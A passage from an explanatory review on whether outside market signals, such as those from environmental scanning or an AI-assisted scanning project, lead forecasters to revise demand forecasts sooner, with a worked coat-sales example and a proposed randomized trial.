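A list like that would help someone starting a table of indicators, but an epidemiologist already knows it. The review draws on VigIA, a Brazilian project to find out whether an AI-assisted scanning system is feasible. To judge such a system in use, an agency would need to score its alerts as the coat importer scored its index, and record whether staff would have heard the news without them.

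### Did the signal arrive in time?

None of these studies measures whether an outside signal led anyone to revise a model sooner than they otherwise would have. Rohrbeck and Kum compare foresight with profits but have no data on forecasts. Fildes and colleagues have forecasts from before and after adjustment but can only infer what prompted each change. Atanasov and colleagues know when people changed their forecasts but not which piece of news persuaded them. Aarhus University's *Corporate foresight improves company performance* comes closest, reporting that one company in 20 adjusts its course to expected market changes, but it gives no timing.

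A company could measure the effect of scanning on its forecasts by keeping the unrevised forecast running beside the revised one. The second-hand site began taking 80 sales a week from the coat chain in week 6, but the CUSUM chart did not signal until the end of week 8, so a correction based on errors would have started in week 9. If the marketing manager had noticed the new listings in week 6, the analyst could have cut the forecast by 80 from week 7, two weeks earlier.

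| Week | Error if the analyst waits for the alarm | Error if the analyst acts on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −90 | −10 |
| 8 | −80 | 0 |

Acting on the signal reduced forecast error by 160 coats, with no benefit after week 8, when both forecasts would have been corrected. If the signal had been a false alarm, the same cut would have made two good forecasts about 80 coats too low each. On this measure, acting at once reduces error on average only if such signals are right more than half the time. PJM could add the unrevised forecast to its yearly comparison of forecast and actual demand from data centres with almost no extra work.

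A retailer with 500 products could go further and run an experiment like the one on training. It would collect outside signals for every product but pass them on to planners for only half, chosen at random. After a year it could compare the forecast errors of the two halves and see how many days earlier the informed planners revised their forecasts. Planners who received signals would have to keep them from colleagues in the same office.
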